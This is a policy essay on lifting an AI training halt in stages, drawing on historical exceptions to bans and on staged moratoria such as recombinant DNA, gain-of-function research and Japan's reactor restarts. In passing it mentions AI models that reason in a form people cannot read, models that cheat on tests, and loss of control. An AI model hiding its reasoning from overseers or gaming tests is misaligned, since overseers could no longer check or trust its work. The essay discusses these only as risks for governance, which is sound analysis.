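The incentive to race depends largely on how much more the winner gets than the runner-up. A licence that lets each company keep its results does little to reduce that difference, and may increase it if few companies hold licences. Licensed companies could still compete to finish the next training run, and each would have a reason to present its safety case as early as possible. A shared ceiling helps because the first company to reach it cannot go further while the others catch up.

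Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow this kind of race without ending it. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve its successors. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait for its own frontier models and exempts safety work. If every company has to wait, the order in which they finish may not change, but people would have more time to study each model before it helps build the next.

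Plan A would require companies to publish new algorithms immediately, which gives them less reason to spend heavily on finding them. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives the example of models that reason in a form people cannot read. Companies have some reason to develop such models because a competitor might do so first, but that reason goes away if everyone can see and copy the competitor's attempt. Some incentive would remain, because a company that moves first can still win customers and because, the paper estimates, about a third of progress in algorithms would not leak, for example because it consists of large datasets.

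A joint project would end racing between its members only if they could not easily turn it to their own use. Otherwise they would compete for the director's post, the location of the data centres and early access to the models. A member could also learn from the project and then leave, or seize the facilities on its territory. Plan A tries to discourage this by putting China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where each country's rival could move against them if the deal collapsed. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries for a similar reason. A joint project would need such an arrangement even more, because no competing developers would exist to limit what someone could do after taking it over.

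As a first step after a halt, licensing a small number of training runs under a ceiling shared with rival states is more practical than either larger scheme. It needs no new international laboratory, and companies would not have to publish all their research. But the ceiling has to apply to every licence holder at once and rise only when the states agree that the evidence is good enough. Otherwise, the licences would only determine which companies continue the race.

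## Did exceptions to past bans grow?

A licence to train a few frontier models during a halt would be an exception to a ban, and governments have granted exceptions to other bans before. The table covers six exceptions to five bans, because the ban on methyl bromide, a pesticide gas, had two.

| Ban | Exception | Who decided on its use | Cap or end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water (1963) | Underground tests | Each state | Neither, until a 1974 treaty limited the size of tests |
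| Methyl bromide (2005 in developed countries) | Critical uses, mostly in farming | All members of the treaty | A tonnage for each use, normally for one year |
| Methyl bromide | Quarantine and pre-shipment treatment | Each state | Neither |
| Outdoor use of three neonicotinoid insecticides in the EU (2018) | Emergencies | Each national government | 120 days, but renewable |
| Commercial whaling (1985/86 season) | Scientific research | Each state | Neither |
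| International trade in African ivory (1989) | Sales of government stocks in 1999 and 2008 | All members of the treaty | Fixed stocks, one sale at a time |

### Underground nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. They left out underground tests mainly because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. An explosion in the atmosphere is easy to detect from abroad, but a small underground one can resemble an earthquake. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

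The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests In The Atmosphere* (1963), printed by the NUS Centre for International Law, allows underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's border. Its first article also refers to a future treaty banning all tests, "including all such explosions underground", but that treaty took another 33 years.

In the meantime, the two superpowers tested more than before. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 1,030 American and 715 Soviet tests, 568 of them by the end of 1963 and 1,177 afterwards. The two countries' combined average rose from about 30 tests a year between 1945 and 1963 to about 41 between 1964 and 1992. The treaty looks better if the comparison starts with 1961 and 1962, when the two countries carried out 244 tests after a voluntary pause collapsed, a rate they never reached again.

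The treaty still reduced radioactive fallout, which was one of its aims. The *List of nuclear weapons tests*, an online compilation, gives total yields of 545 megatons for the world's 520 atmospheric explosions and 90 megatons for about 1,352 underground ones. The average underground test was therefore about a sixteenth the size of the average atmospheric one, and it released little fallout if the ground contained the explosion. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* lists France and China as never having signed. France continued atmospheric testing until 1974 and China until 1980.

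The exception eventually shrank. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each underground test to 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all tests but has not entered into force. The end of the Cold War probably did more to stop the testing than the 1963 treaty did.

### The two exemptions for methyl bromide

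Methyl bromide kills pests in soil, grain stores and shipping containers, but it damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, required developed countries to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015.

To get a critical-use exemption, a government had to request a specific number of tonnes for each use, such as growing strawberries, and show that its farmers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. A committee of experts reviewed the request, and the members of the treaty then decided together how much to allow.

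This exemption started out large. For 2005, the members approved about 16,000 tonnes, more than a quarter of what developed countries had used in 1991. They disagreed so strongly about the American share that they held an extraordinary meeting in 2004 to settle it. But the approved amounts soon fell. The United States had permission for about 9,550 tonnes in 2005 and 235 tonnes in 2016, and it has had no critical-use exemption since. By 2022, the total approved worldwide was below 100 tonnes.

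The other exemption covers treatments that stop pests from crossing borders, including fumigation required by quarantine rules and treatment of cargo shortly before export. Each government decides which treatments qualify and reports the total, but needs no one's approval. Use under this exemption has been roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide since the late 1990s, and has exceeded all the controlled uses combined since about 2009. The EU stopped such use in 2010, while Asian countries increased theirs, partly because a 2002 standard required exporters to treat wooden pallets and crates. The treaty's experts have estimated that available alternatives could replace about a third of this use.

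Governments can also disagree about which exemption applies. The United States counted some fumigation of nursery soil as quarantine treatment, although most soil fumigation needed a critical-use permit.

Of the five cases, this one comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the chemical and the treaty are the same. It suggests that caps and outside approval help limit exceptions. However, the two groups of users also differed. Strawberry growers gradually got other fumigants and resistant plants, whereas an exporter may have to use methyl bromide because the importing country requires it. Governments may have left quarantine use uncapped because they expected methyl bromide to be harder to replace there.

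### Emergency permits for neonicotinoids

In 2018, the EU banned the outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. An emergency provision in EU pesticide law lets a national government authorise a product for up to 120 days if it sees no other reasonable way to contain a danger to crops.

The time limit did little to restrict pesticide use on sugar beet, which farmers sow once a year. A 120-day permit covered the sowing season, and a government could issue another the next spring. Pesticide Action Network Europe, a campaign group, counted 236 emergency authorisations for banned pesticides between 2019 and 2022. Nearly half were for neonicotinoids.

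Repeated permits do not prove that governments abused the rule. The EU's food safety agency reviewed 17 authorisations for sugar beet from 2020 and 2021 and found all of them justified, either because farmers had no alternative or because pests might become resistant to the alternatives. In 2020, France lost almost a third of its beet harvest to a virus spread by aphids, and then changed its own, stricter law to allow treated seeds for a few years. But the European Commission considered some permits unjustified, and in 2020 it prohibited Romania and Lithuania from repeating certain ones.

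The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed the exception in January 2023, in a case about permits that Belgium had issued in 2018. It ruled that governments cannot use the emergency provision to allow seeds treated with a product that the EU has expressly banned for that purpose. Within days, France abandoned its plan to allow treated seeds for a third year. The ruling came more than four years after the Belgian permits, and by then farmers had sown several crops under such permits.

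After leaving the EU, Britain continued to issue its own permits, which let farmers use treated seeds only if a forecast of virus infection exceeded a set level. In 2021 the forecast was too low, so nobody could use the seeds. The government raised the required level from 19% in 2022 to 63% in 2023. Forecasts exceeded the required level each year from 2022 to 2024, and the government refused a permit in 2025.

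### Whales killed for research

The International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. But the 1946 whaling convention lets any government issue permits to kill as many whales as it chooses for research. It also requires that the carcasses be processed as far as practicable, so the meat can be sold. The Commission's scientists may criticise a permit but cannot block it.

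Iceland, Norway and South Korea also used this exception, but Japan used it most. Its catches of minke whales in the Antarctic rose and then fell:

| Season | Minke whales Japan killed in the Antarctic |
|---|---|
| 1987/88 | 273 |
| 2005/06 | 853 |
| 2012/13 | 103 |
| 2014/15 | 0 |
| 2015/16 | 333 |

The fall to 103 came before any court ruling and was partly due to activists obstructing the fleet. Australia had meanwhile sued Japan at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2014, by twelve votes to four, that the permits for Japan's Antarctic programme at the time were not for purposes of scientific research. The judges asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims, without trying to define science. They found that Japan had not justified the size of its catches and had hardly considered non-lethal methods. Since 2005, the programme had produced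 only two peer-reviewed papers that Japan could show had used the whales it killed.

Japan cancelled the permits and caught no whales in the Antarctic the next season. It then began a new research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, well under half of the 2005/06 catch. In 2019 it left the Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The initial quota was 383 whales a year, compared with the more than 600 a year it had planned to kill in the Antarctic and the North Pacific combined under its last research programmes.

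The exception tripled in size, then shrank. Japan, its main user, eventually left the ban, but then killed fewer whales than it had under the exception. Weak demand for whale meat in Japan may explain this better than the law does.

### The one-off ivory sales

Members of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, banned international trade in African ivory in 1989. Ten years later they let Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe sell about 50 tonnes from government stocks to Japan. In 2008 the same three countries and South Africa sold 62 tonnes to China and 45 tonnes to Japan. The ivory came from elephants that had died naturally or that officials had killed legally. The sellers had to accept a nine-year moratorium on further proposals.

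Supporters of the sales expected legal ivory to replace some of the poached ivory. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, found that poaching increased instead. They measured it by the share of dead elephants that poachers had killed, known as PIKE:

PIKE = illegally killed elephants found ÷ all dead elephants found

The ratio is more reliable than a simple count because rangers who search a park more thoroughly find more carcasses of both kinds, so PIKE should stay about the same. Hsiang and Sekar used annual figures for 2003 to 2013 from 77 sites in 38 African and Asian countries. They adjusted for lasting differences between sites and looked for a sudden change in 2008, beyond any existing trend. Poachers could hardly have anticipated the decision to let China buy, since CITES had rejected the same request in a tied vote the year before.

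Average PIKE was 0.34 before 2008 and 0.50 from then on. After accounting for trends, the sudden increase in 2008 was 0.13, from 0.34 to 0.47. To convert this into a poaching rate, Hsiang and Sekar used the average number of carcasses per site that poachers had not killed, 13.57 in 2007 and 13.09 in 2008. These numbers imply the following number of poached elephants per site:

- 2007: 13.57 × 0.34 ÷ 0.66 = 7.0
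- 2008: 13.09 × 0.47 ÷ 0.53 = 11.6

That is an increase of about 66%. Hsiang and Sekar also estimated that ivory smuggling out of Africa increased by about 71%.

They suggest that a legal sale could encourage poaching in two ways. It may make ivory more respectable, which would increase demand, and it may help dealers pass off illegal ivory as legal. In China, every legal carving above a certain size needed an identity card with a photograph. Dealers kept the cards when they sold the carvings and reused them for similar pieces made from smuggled tusks.

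This method's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The sale affected the whole world at once, so Hsiang and Sekar had to assume that nothing else important changed suddenly in 2008. They found no similar jump in natural elephant deaths or in Chinese purchases of gold and jewellery. The estimate changed little when they varied their assumptions about trends, but adding the incomplete data for 2002 reduced the jump to about 0.10 and made it only marginally significant. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

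### The dispute over the 2008 estimate

The technical advisory group for CITES's data on poaching and the ivory trade said in *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016) that Hsiang and Sekar's study should not inform policy. Its main objection was that the study gave every site equal weight, so a site with two dead elephants counted as much as one with 200. The group said that the jump disappears when sites with more carcasses count for more. In the monitoring programme's own analysis, poaching began to rise in 2006 and climbed fairly steadily until 2011, apart from a dip in 2009.

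In *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, Do, Levchenko and Ma came to a similar conclusion. They found the jump only at small sites, whereas seven of the 77 sites accounted for more than half of all the poached elephants. At a site with three carcasses, a ranger who classifies one more death as poaching can raise PIKE from a third to two thirds. They found that randomly reclassifying seven carcasses at the smallest sites, out of nearly 1,000 found in 2008, was enough to make the jump statistically insignificant. The monitoring programme had also received a large grant around that time, which may have helped rangers recognise more illegal killings.

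Hsiang and Sekar disagreed on nearly every point. When they weighted each site by its average number of carcasses, the jump was still 0.128. According to the World Bank's *Weekly links September 30*, they also said that Do and colleagues had made statistical and coding errors, and that the jump appears at large sites too once these are corrected. *A statistically robust method for analyzing illegal elephant poaching* (faustusnotes, 2016), a blog post that the advisory group cites against the study's statistical model, still estimated that PIKE rose by 25% after the sale.

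The advisory group also mentioned other possible causes, including the financial crisis, cheaper shipping and the moratorium on further sales. In *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016), Hsiang and Sekar replied that shipping costs fell in 2009, too late to explain a jump in 2008, and that CITES had announced the moratorium in 2007. These are good answers about shipping and the moratorium, but they cannot rule out causes that nobody has thought of or measured.

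Prices are harder for Hsiang and Sekar to explain. Do and colleagues found no marked change in the price of raw ivory in Africa or China in 2008. In a later, peer-reviewed paper, *The Price Elasticity of African Elephant Poaching* (2021), Do, Levchenko and colleagues estimated that a 10% higher price brings only about 4% more illegal ivory. At that rate, prices would have had to more than triple to increase poaching by 66%. Hsiang and Sekar argue that prices are weak evidence, because easier smuggling would lower them while higher demand would raise them. This is a reasonable answer for prices in China, but in Africa both changes should have raised what smugglers were willing to pay poachers.

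Some evidence also suggests that the sale did not make ivory more respectable. *Study finds public opinion on ivory in China shifts over two decades* (McAlpine, 2023) describes a Yale-led analysis which found that Chinese public opinion became more negative about ivory after the sale. The problem of dealers disguising illegal ivory would remain.

PIKE probably rose at the average site, but it remains disputed whether total poaching jumped in 2008, and it is even less certain that the sale caused any jump. The evidence also counts against the supporters' prediction, since neither side found a lasting fall in poaching after the sale. Even a small, capped exception may therefore affect the market that remains banned, although this case does not prove it.

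The legal exception for ivory has not grown since 2008. The second sale was about twice the size of the first and added a second buyer, but CITES has not approved another sale of this kind since then. Steynberg and Smit report in *CITES votes no to Namibia’s ivory, rhino horn trade proposal* that in 2025 CITES members rejected a Namibian proposal to trade in ivory by 81 votes to 22, with 14 abstentions. Daily Maverick reports that Namibia had wanted to sell 46 tons.

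### Which exceptions shrank and which lasted

Critical uses of methyl bromide declined most clearly, by more than 99% from 2005 to 2022. Quarantine use of the chemical stayed roughly level overall, and underground nuclear testing continued for nearly three decades. Research whaling and emergency permits for neonicotinoids expanded or recurred until courts intervened. None of the six exceptions led governments to abandon the ban for everyone, though underground tests replaced most of the testing that the 1963 treaty prohibited.

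These exceptions seem to differ mainly in who approved their use. Where each government could decide for itself, use mostly lasted or grew until a court, a later treaty or a change in politics reduced it. The two exceptions that needed other states' approval stayed limited. An end date helped much less when a government could renew its own permit, as happened with neonicotinoids. Outside approval is probably not the whole explanation, though, because critical uses also declined as substitutes improved.

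Five cases cannot show how often exceptions grow, especially when they are not a random sample. People remember these exceptions largely because somebody fought over them. The Montreal Protocol also had an exemption for ozone-depleting gases in asthma inhalers, which ended around 2016 after manufacturers had switched to other propellants, and few people outside the field have heard of it. Studies of famous disputes will therefore tend to make exceptions look more dangerous than they are. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because bans that exceptions quickly made ineffective may have disappeared before anyone studied them.

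### Why AI exceptions are harder to contain

Most of these permitted uses did little to advance the banned activity. Fumigating a shipping container does not make it easier to fumigate a strawberry field, and catching whales for research does not increase the number of whales left to catch. If a government withdraws a permit for methyl bromide, the emissions stop soon afterwards.

Nuclear testing is closer to AI in this respect. The treaty removed most of the fallout, but underground tests still gave weapons designers the knowledge to keep improving warheads, including ones small enough for several to fit on a single missile.

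With AI, models built for a permitted use could do some of the research needed for a banned one, as with the coding models discussed earlier. A developer could use small training runs, allowed because they are harmless in themselves, to test any cheaper training methods that such a model found. If the government later withdrew permission, the developer's engineers would still know what they had learned.

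This also makes an exception's growth harder to measure. A tonne of methyl bromide does about the same damage every year, but better algorithms and, as Finke adds, better data let developers train stronger models with the same amount of compute. On the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, governments would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two to keep permitted models equally capable. Under a fixed cap, the exception would grow even if nobody used more compute.

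## How were other moratoria lifted in stages?

Governments wrote most of those exceptions into a ban from the start. In three other cases, scientists or governments stopped the work and then let it return piece by piece. Biologists halted some genetic engineering in 1974, the US government stopped funding certain virus experiments in 2014, and Japan's nuclear reactors all went offline after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The genetic engineering halt has almost disappeared. The funding halt ended in 2017 but returned in broader form in 2025, and more than half of Japan's usable reactors have still not restarted.

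### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1987

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. In 1971, Paul Berg's group at Stanford postponed a plan to modify *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, with DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, unexpected breakthroughs soon overtook this private moratorium. One of them made joining pieces of DNA much simpler, so many other laboratories could do similar work.

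In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as giving bacteria self-copying DNA with genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the second as joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

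The moratorium was meant to last until an international conference could assess the risks. The conference met at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The participants recommended that most of the work resume under precautions. Their main principle was that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible (*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*).

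In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this principle into guidelines with two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3, with higher levels for bacteria less likely to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could use more of one kind of containment to make up for less of the other. To clone random pieces of primate DNA, for example, a laboratory needed either P4 with EK2 bacteria or P3 with EK3 bacteria. Six kinds of experiment remained forbidden, including cloning genes for potent toxins and releasing altered organisms outdoors.

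NIH then loosened the guidelines in steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Lower containment for many experiments, and none for some |
| January 1980 | Most work with K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, moves to the lowest level |
| 1982 | Experiments that had been forbidden become possible with NIH's approval |
| 1987 | A company carries out the first authorised outdoor release, on strawberries in California |

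By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA experiments in the United States needed no special precautions.

### Did evidence or pressure loosen the guidelines?

Considerable evidence supported loosening the restrictions. In June 1977, specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic strain by accident, because it survives poorly in the gut. The same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria would rarely make a working animal protein by chance.

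NIH also tested the danger directly by putting the complete DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 inside a P4 laboratory. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. The results, published in 1979, did not satisfy everyone, because some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when injected.

In 1977, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed. Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of gene cloning, sent NIH an unpublished finding that bacteria could join DNA from different species on their own. Opponents of the bills cited this as proof that the research created nothing new, though critics replied that Cohen's experiment had relied on artificial conditions.

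Competition mattered too. By 1978, the company Genentech and its academic partners had made human insulin in bacteria. NIH's rules bound only the institutions it funded, and foreign laboratories could work under different rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that in 1976 advisers to Europe's molecular biology organisation left each country free to choose between the American and British guidelines.

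The evidence probably justified most of the loosening for K-12, because the tests used that strain. The evidence for other organisms was weaker, and pressure probably explains much of the speed at which the rules were loosened. NIH was in an awkward position throughout because it funded the research it regulated, and scientists dominated its advisory committee at first. However, the loosening continued after the government added more members from outside science in 1978.

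Nobody has linked an epidemic to this research in the fifty years since, which fits the view that the original fears were exaggerated. The guidelines have also outlasted the restrictions. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards but remove "red tape" for low-risk work (*Request for Comment*, 2026). A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that the policy would extend to unmodified natural disease agents. NIH can widen the rules this way partly because the local safety committees that the guidelines created still exist.

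### Gain-of-function research on pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property, and the controversial kind makes a pathogen more dangerous. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters thought such work would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in nature, while opponents feared a laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

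In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, NIH's director at the time, although some early reports gave 18. NIH let ten of the 21 resume before the pause ended, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers needed to adapt the virus to mice to test drugs and vaccines. The other eleven projects remained paused for up to three years.

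NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. From then on, a committee in its parent department, Health and Human Services, was to review each proposal that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. The committee asked, for example, whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the benefits justified the risk.

Critics objected to three features of this review:

- **Few projects reached it.** By 2021 the committee had reviewed only three. NIH's own institutes decided which proposals to send, and work on vaccines or on monitoring natural viruses was largely exempt.
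- **The public saw little of it.** The department approved work in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories in 2018, but the public learned of this from journalists in 2019. The department did not name the reviewers.
- **The rule required a prediction.** Officials had to judge whether an experiment could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce a dangerous virus, and the US government's audit office found that standard too vague.

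The small number of reviews does not prove that the system failed, since few laboratories may have wanted to do such work. Outsiders could not check whether this was the reason, because NIH published little about the proposals it decided not to send for review.

One dispute shows how hard it can be to predict an experiment's results. In 2016, NIH decided that bat coronavirus research by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the pause. It required EcoHealth to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021, NIH said that EcoHealth had not promptly reported such a result in mice, which EcoHealth disputed. The threshold was clear and measurable, but NIH relied on the researchers to report when they had crossed it.

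### The American policy of 2025 and 2026

The government wrote a broader review policy in 2024, but it never properly took effect. In May 2025, a day before it was due to start, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write a stricter policy. In September, the magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that NIH still appeared to be funding risky virology.

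虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the suspension stopped 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Their inclusion is surprising because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The total is nearly twice that of 2014, and all 40 projects were to remain suspended when the new policy came out.

That policy, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), covers any biological agent and lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks or is substantially likely to produce one of these outcomes, if it could seriously harm society. If research only might produce such an outcome, an agency can fund it after a review by a new independent body. The scientists must first change the experiment so that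 it stays outside the prohibited category.

The new body fixes some of the earlier faults. It must name its members and publish an annual report, and it may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is harmless. Researchers who fail to report dangerous results can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the funding agencies set up the body, and it can only advise them. Privately funded research also remains largely outside the ban.

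The suspension ends only when the review body exists and the agencies have issued guidance on how to apply the policy. The policy gave the agencies 90 days to set up the body but set inconsistent deadlines for the guidance, 180 days in one passage and 120 in another. This is still a better condition for lifting a suspension than a vague promise to resume when it is safe, because outsiders can check whether the body and the guidance exist.

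Scientists disagree about the policy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, thinks it could prove too lenient or too strict, according to the article on 虎嗅网. His concern is fair because the definition of banned research requires weighing benefits against harm, so two reviewers could classify the same experiment differently. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert, thinks the policy will discourage all research on infectious disease. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) worry that the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, largely welcomes it. He supports the case-by-case review because no list can cover everything researchers might try.

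### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Japan had 54 reactors, and most of the undamaged ones ran until their next routine inspection and then stayed off. *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* dates the last shutdown to May 2012.

The Japanese government restarted two reactors at the Ohi plant in July 2012, before it had created a new regulator. They ran for little more than a year. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened in September 2012 and introduced stricter standards in July 2013. The first reactor to restart under those standards did so in August 2015.

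Each reactor needs its own approval. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority reviews changes to the reactor's design, the construction plan and the safety procedures, then inspects the reactor before and after it starts. *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, from the energy ministry (METI), explains that a reactor cannot restart immediately after approval because the operator also needs the support of local communities. In practice the governor of the prefecture must agree, though no law requires it.

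The reactor-by-reactor list in JAIF's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2026), from the nuclear industry's association, gives the position in August 2026. Adjusted for two applications withdrawn in September, the 54 reactors divide as follows:

| Position in late 2026 | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Closed permanently since the accident | 21 |
| Restarted | 15 |
| Approved, not yet restarted | 3 |
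| Under review | 4 |
| Application withdrawn | 2 |
| Refused | 1 |
| No application made | 8 |

Not all 15 reactors run at once, because they stop regularly for inspection. The Straits Times' *Japan’s top Chubu execs to resign, application to restart nuclear reactors withdrawn* reports that only 11 were operating in August.

Japan's reactor restarts have slowed. Nine reactors had returned to commercial operation by the end of 2018, and six have done so since. The quickest, Sendai 1, took just over two years from application to commercial operation, while TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 took twelve and a half. It passed its safety review in 2017, but the NRA barred it from operating in 2021 over serious security failings and lifted the ban only in 2023, according to The Independent's *World’s largest nuclear plant restarts for first time since Fukushima meltdown*. *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits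 a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026) reports that in November 2026 TEPCO postponed the restart of a second reactor there after finding a construction problem.

A restart can also be temporary. Operators must build a backup control facility for use in a terrorist attack within five years of the approval of their main construction plan. In 2019 the NRA decided to shut any reactor that missed the deadline, and Sendai 1 had to stop for several months in 2020 as a result. Courts have halted restarted reactors too, including two at Takahama in 2016.

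The only refusal came in November 2024. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*, the NRA had found that the Tsuruga 2 reactor failed its standards because of an active fault underneath it.

The withdrawn applications are more worrying. Chubu Electric had applied to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, in an earthquake-prone area. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications* reports that the company selected favourable earthquake data while appearing to follow a proper method, and later overwrote some of the data to hide this. The NRA began interviewing company officials only after an outside whistleblower came forward, about a decade after Chubu applied. An independent committee found that workers felt pressured by senior managers to manipulate the data, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for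 Hamaoka units* (2026). Chubu still plans to reapply.

Meanwhile the government has become much keener on restarts. In 2025 it dropped a commitment, made in 2014, to reduce dependence on nuclear power. It has also changed the age limit for reactors, as World Nuclear Association's *Japan* describes. A reactor may run for 40 years plus a possible 20, but years spent offline no longer count. The halt has therefore loosened a separate safety rule, since a reactor that was offline for twelve years could run until it was 72 years old.

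### Why the three halts ended so differently

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Japanese reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Nearly complete relaxation within about eight years | Review, then a new suspension | 15 of 33 usable reactors back after 15 years |
| Reviewer | NIH, which also funded the work | The funder's parent department, later a separate advisory body | A separate regulator with power to refuse |
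| Cost of delay | Fell on scientists and new companies | Fell on a few dozen projects, perhaps on vaccines | Fell on anyone who paid for electricity |
| Visible hazard | No known outbreak | Accidents, but no agreed case of a pandemic | Meltdowns and mass evacuation |
| Ease of inspection | Low, many ordinary laboratories | Low, depends on predicting results | High for the plant, lower for the data |

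A costly moratorium is not necessarily lifted quickly. The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026) reports that TEPCO's power bills are at least 10% higher than those of two utilities that have restarted more reactors. This cost is large and widely shared, yet Japan restarted its reactors more slowly than American biologists eased their limits on DNA research. The biologists restricted by the DNA rules also supplied most of the expertise for revising them, whereas Japanese households had no such role in reactor reviews.

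An independent reviewer seems to have mattered more. Investigators criticised TEPCO for colluding with the safety authorities before 2011, and the NRA has since refused to approve one reactor and barred an approved plant from operating. But Hamaoka shows that an independent regulator can still depend on a company's data. The same could happen with a safety case for AI training, which is a good reason to give evaluators direct access to a developer's systems.

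The kind of hazard also affected how much people could learn by resuming. Recombinant DNA researchers feared that common bacteria would become dangerous, which they could test in mice. With gain-of-function research, the main fear is a rare accident with enormous consequences, and years without one prove little. Suppose each laboratory has a 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. Ten laboratories would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one:

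0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

A clean record would therefore hardly distinguish this risk from no risk, even though a 0.1% chance might be unacceptable for an event that could kill millions.

AI combines features of all three cases. A large data centre resembles a reactor because inspectors can find it, count its chips and switch it off. A training run is more like a virus experiment because officials have to decide whether to allow it before anyone knows what it will produce. Small, permitted runs could provide evidence about common failures, such as models that cheat on tests, much as the mouse experiments did for K-12, but they would provide much less evidence about a rare loss of control of a stronger model.

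## Why might a partial lifting slide into a full one, and which rules could hold it?

Biologists lifted nearly all their limits on recombinant DNA within about eight years, while Japan has kept more than half of its usable reactors shut down for fifteen years. A partial lifting of an AI halt could slide towards a full one in four ways. Governments might fail to agree on where the remaining limit lies, or allowing some work might build political support for allowing more. Developers might relabel forbidden work as permitted work. Better training methods would also weaken a fixed limit, even if everyone obeyed it.

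### Losing a clear line

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how enemies limit a war while fighting it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) considers why armies did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War. "No gas" was a simple rule, while "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. A rule allowing gas only against soldiers, or only for the defending side, might have made sense, but neither side could have known which version the other had in mind.

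Similar reasoning explains why concessions can be hard to stop. Schelling argues that a negotiator who has demanded 60% can credibly stop at 50%, because half is an obvious place to stop. If the negotiator drops to 49%, the other side will expect more concessions. Raising a compute threshold works the same way. If governments raise it from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, companies will ask why it could not be 3 × 10²⁴. A round number such as 10²⁵ is only slightly easier to defend, because 10²⁶ is just as round.

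Schelling argues in *Arms and Influence* that once a government accepts using nuclear weapons against one exceptional target, it will find it easier to justify a second that is almost as important (quoted in Isegoria, *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, 2026). Exceptions to a halt could multiply in the same way. A government that permits a very large model for cancer research will struggle to refuse one for heart disease.

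A partial lifting can counter this slide by stopping at a difference in kind. When the United States helped French forces in Indochina, it sent equipment but no troops, and Schelling thinks this limit was convincing because everyone could recognise it. Sending a few ground troops would not have shown how many more might follow. A partial lifting could similarly allow models on a company's own servers but no published weights, or inference but no training.

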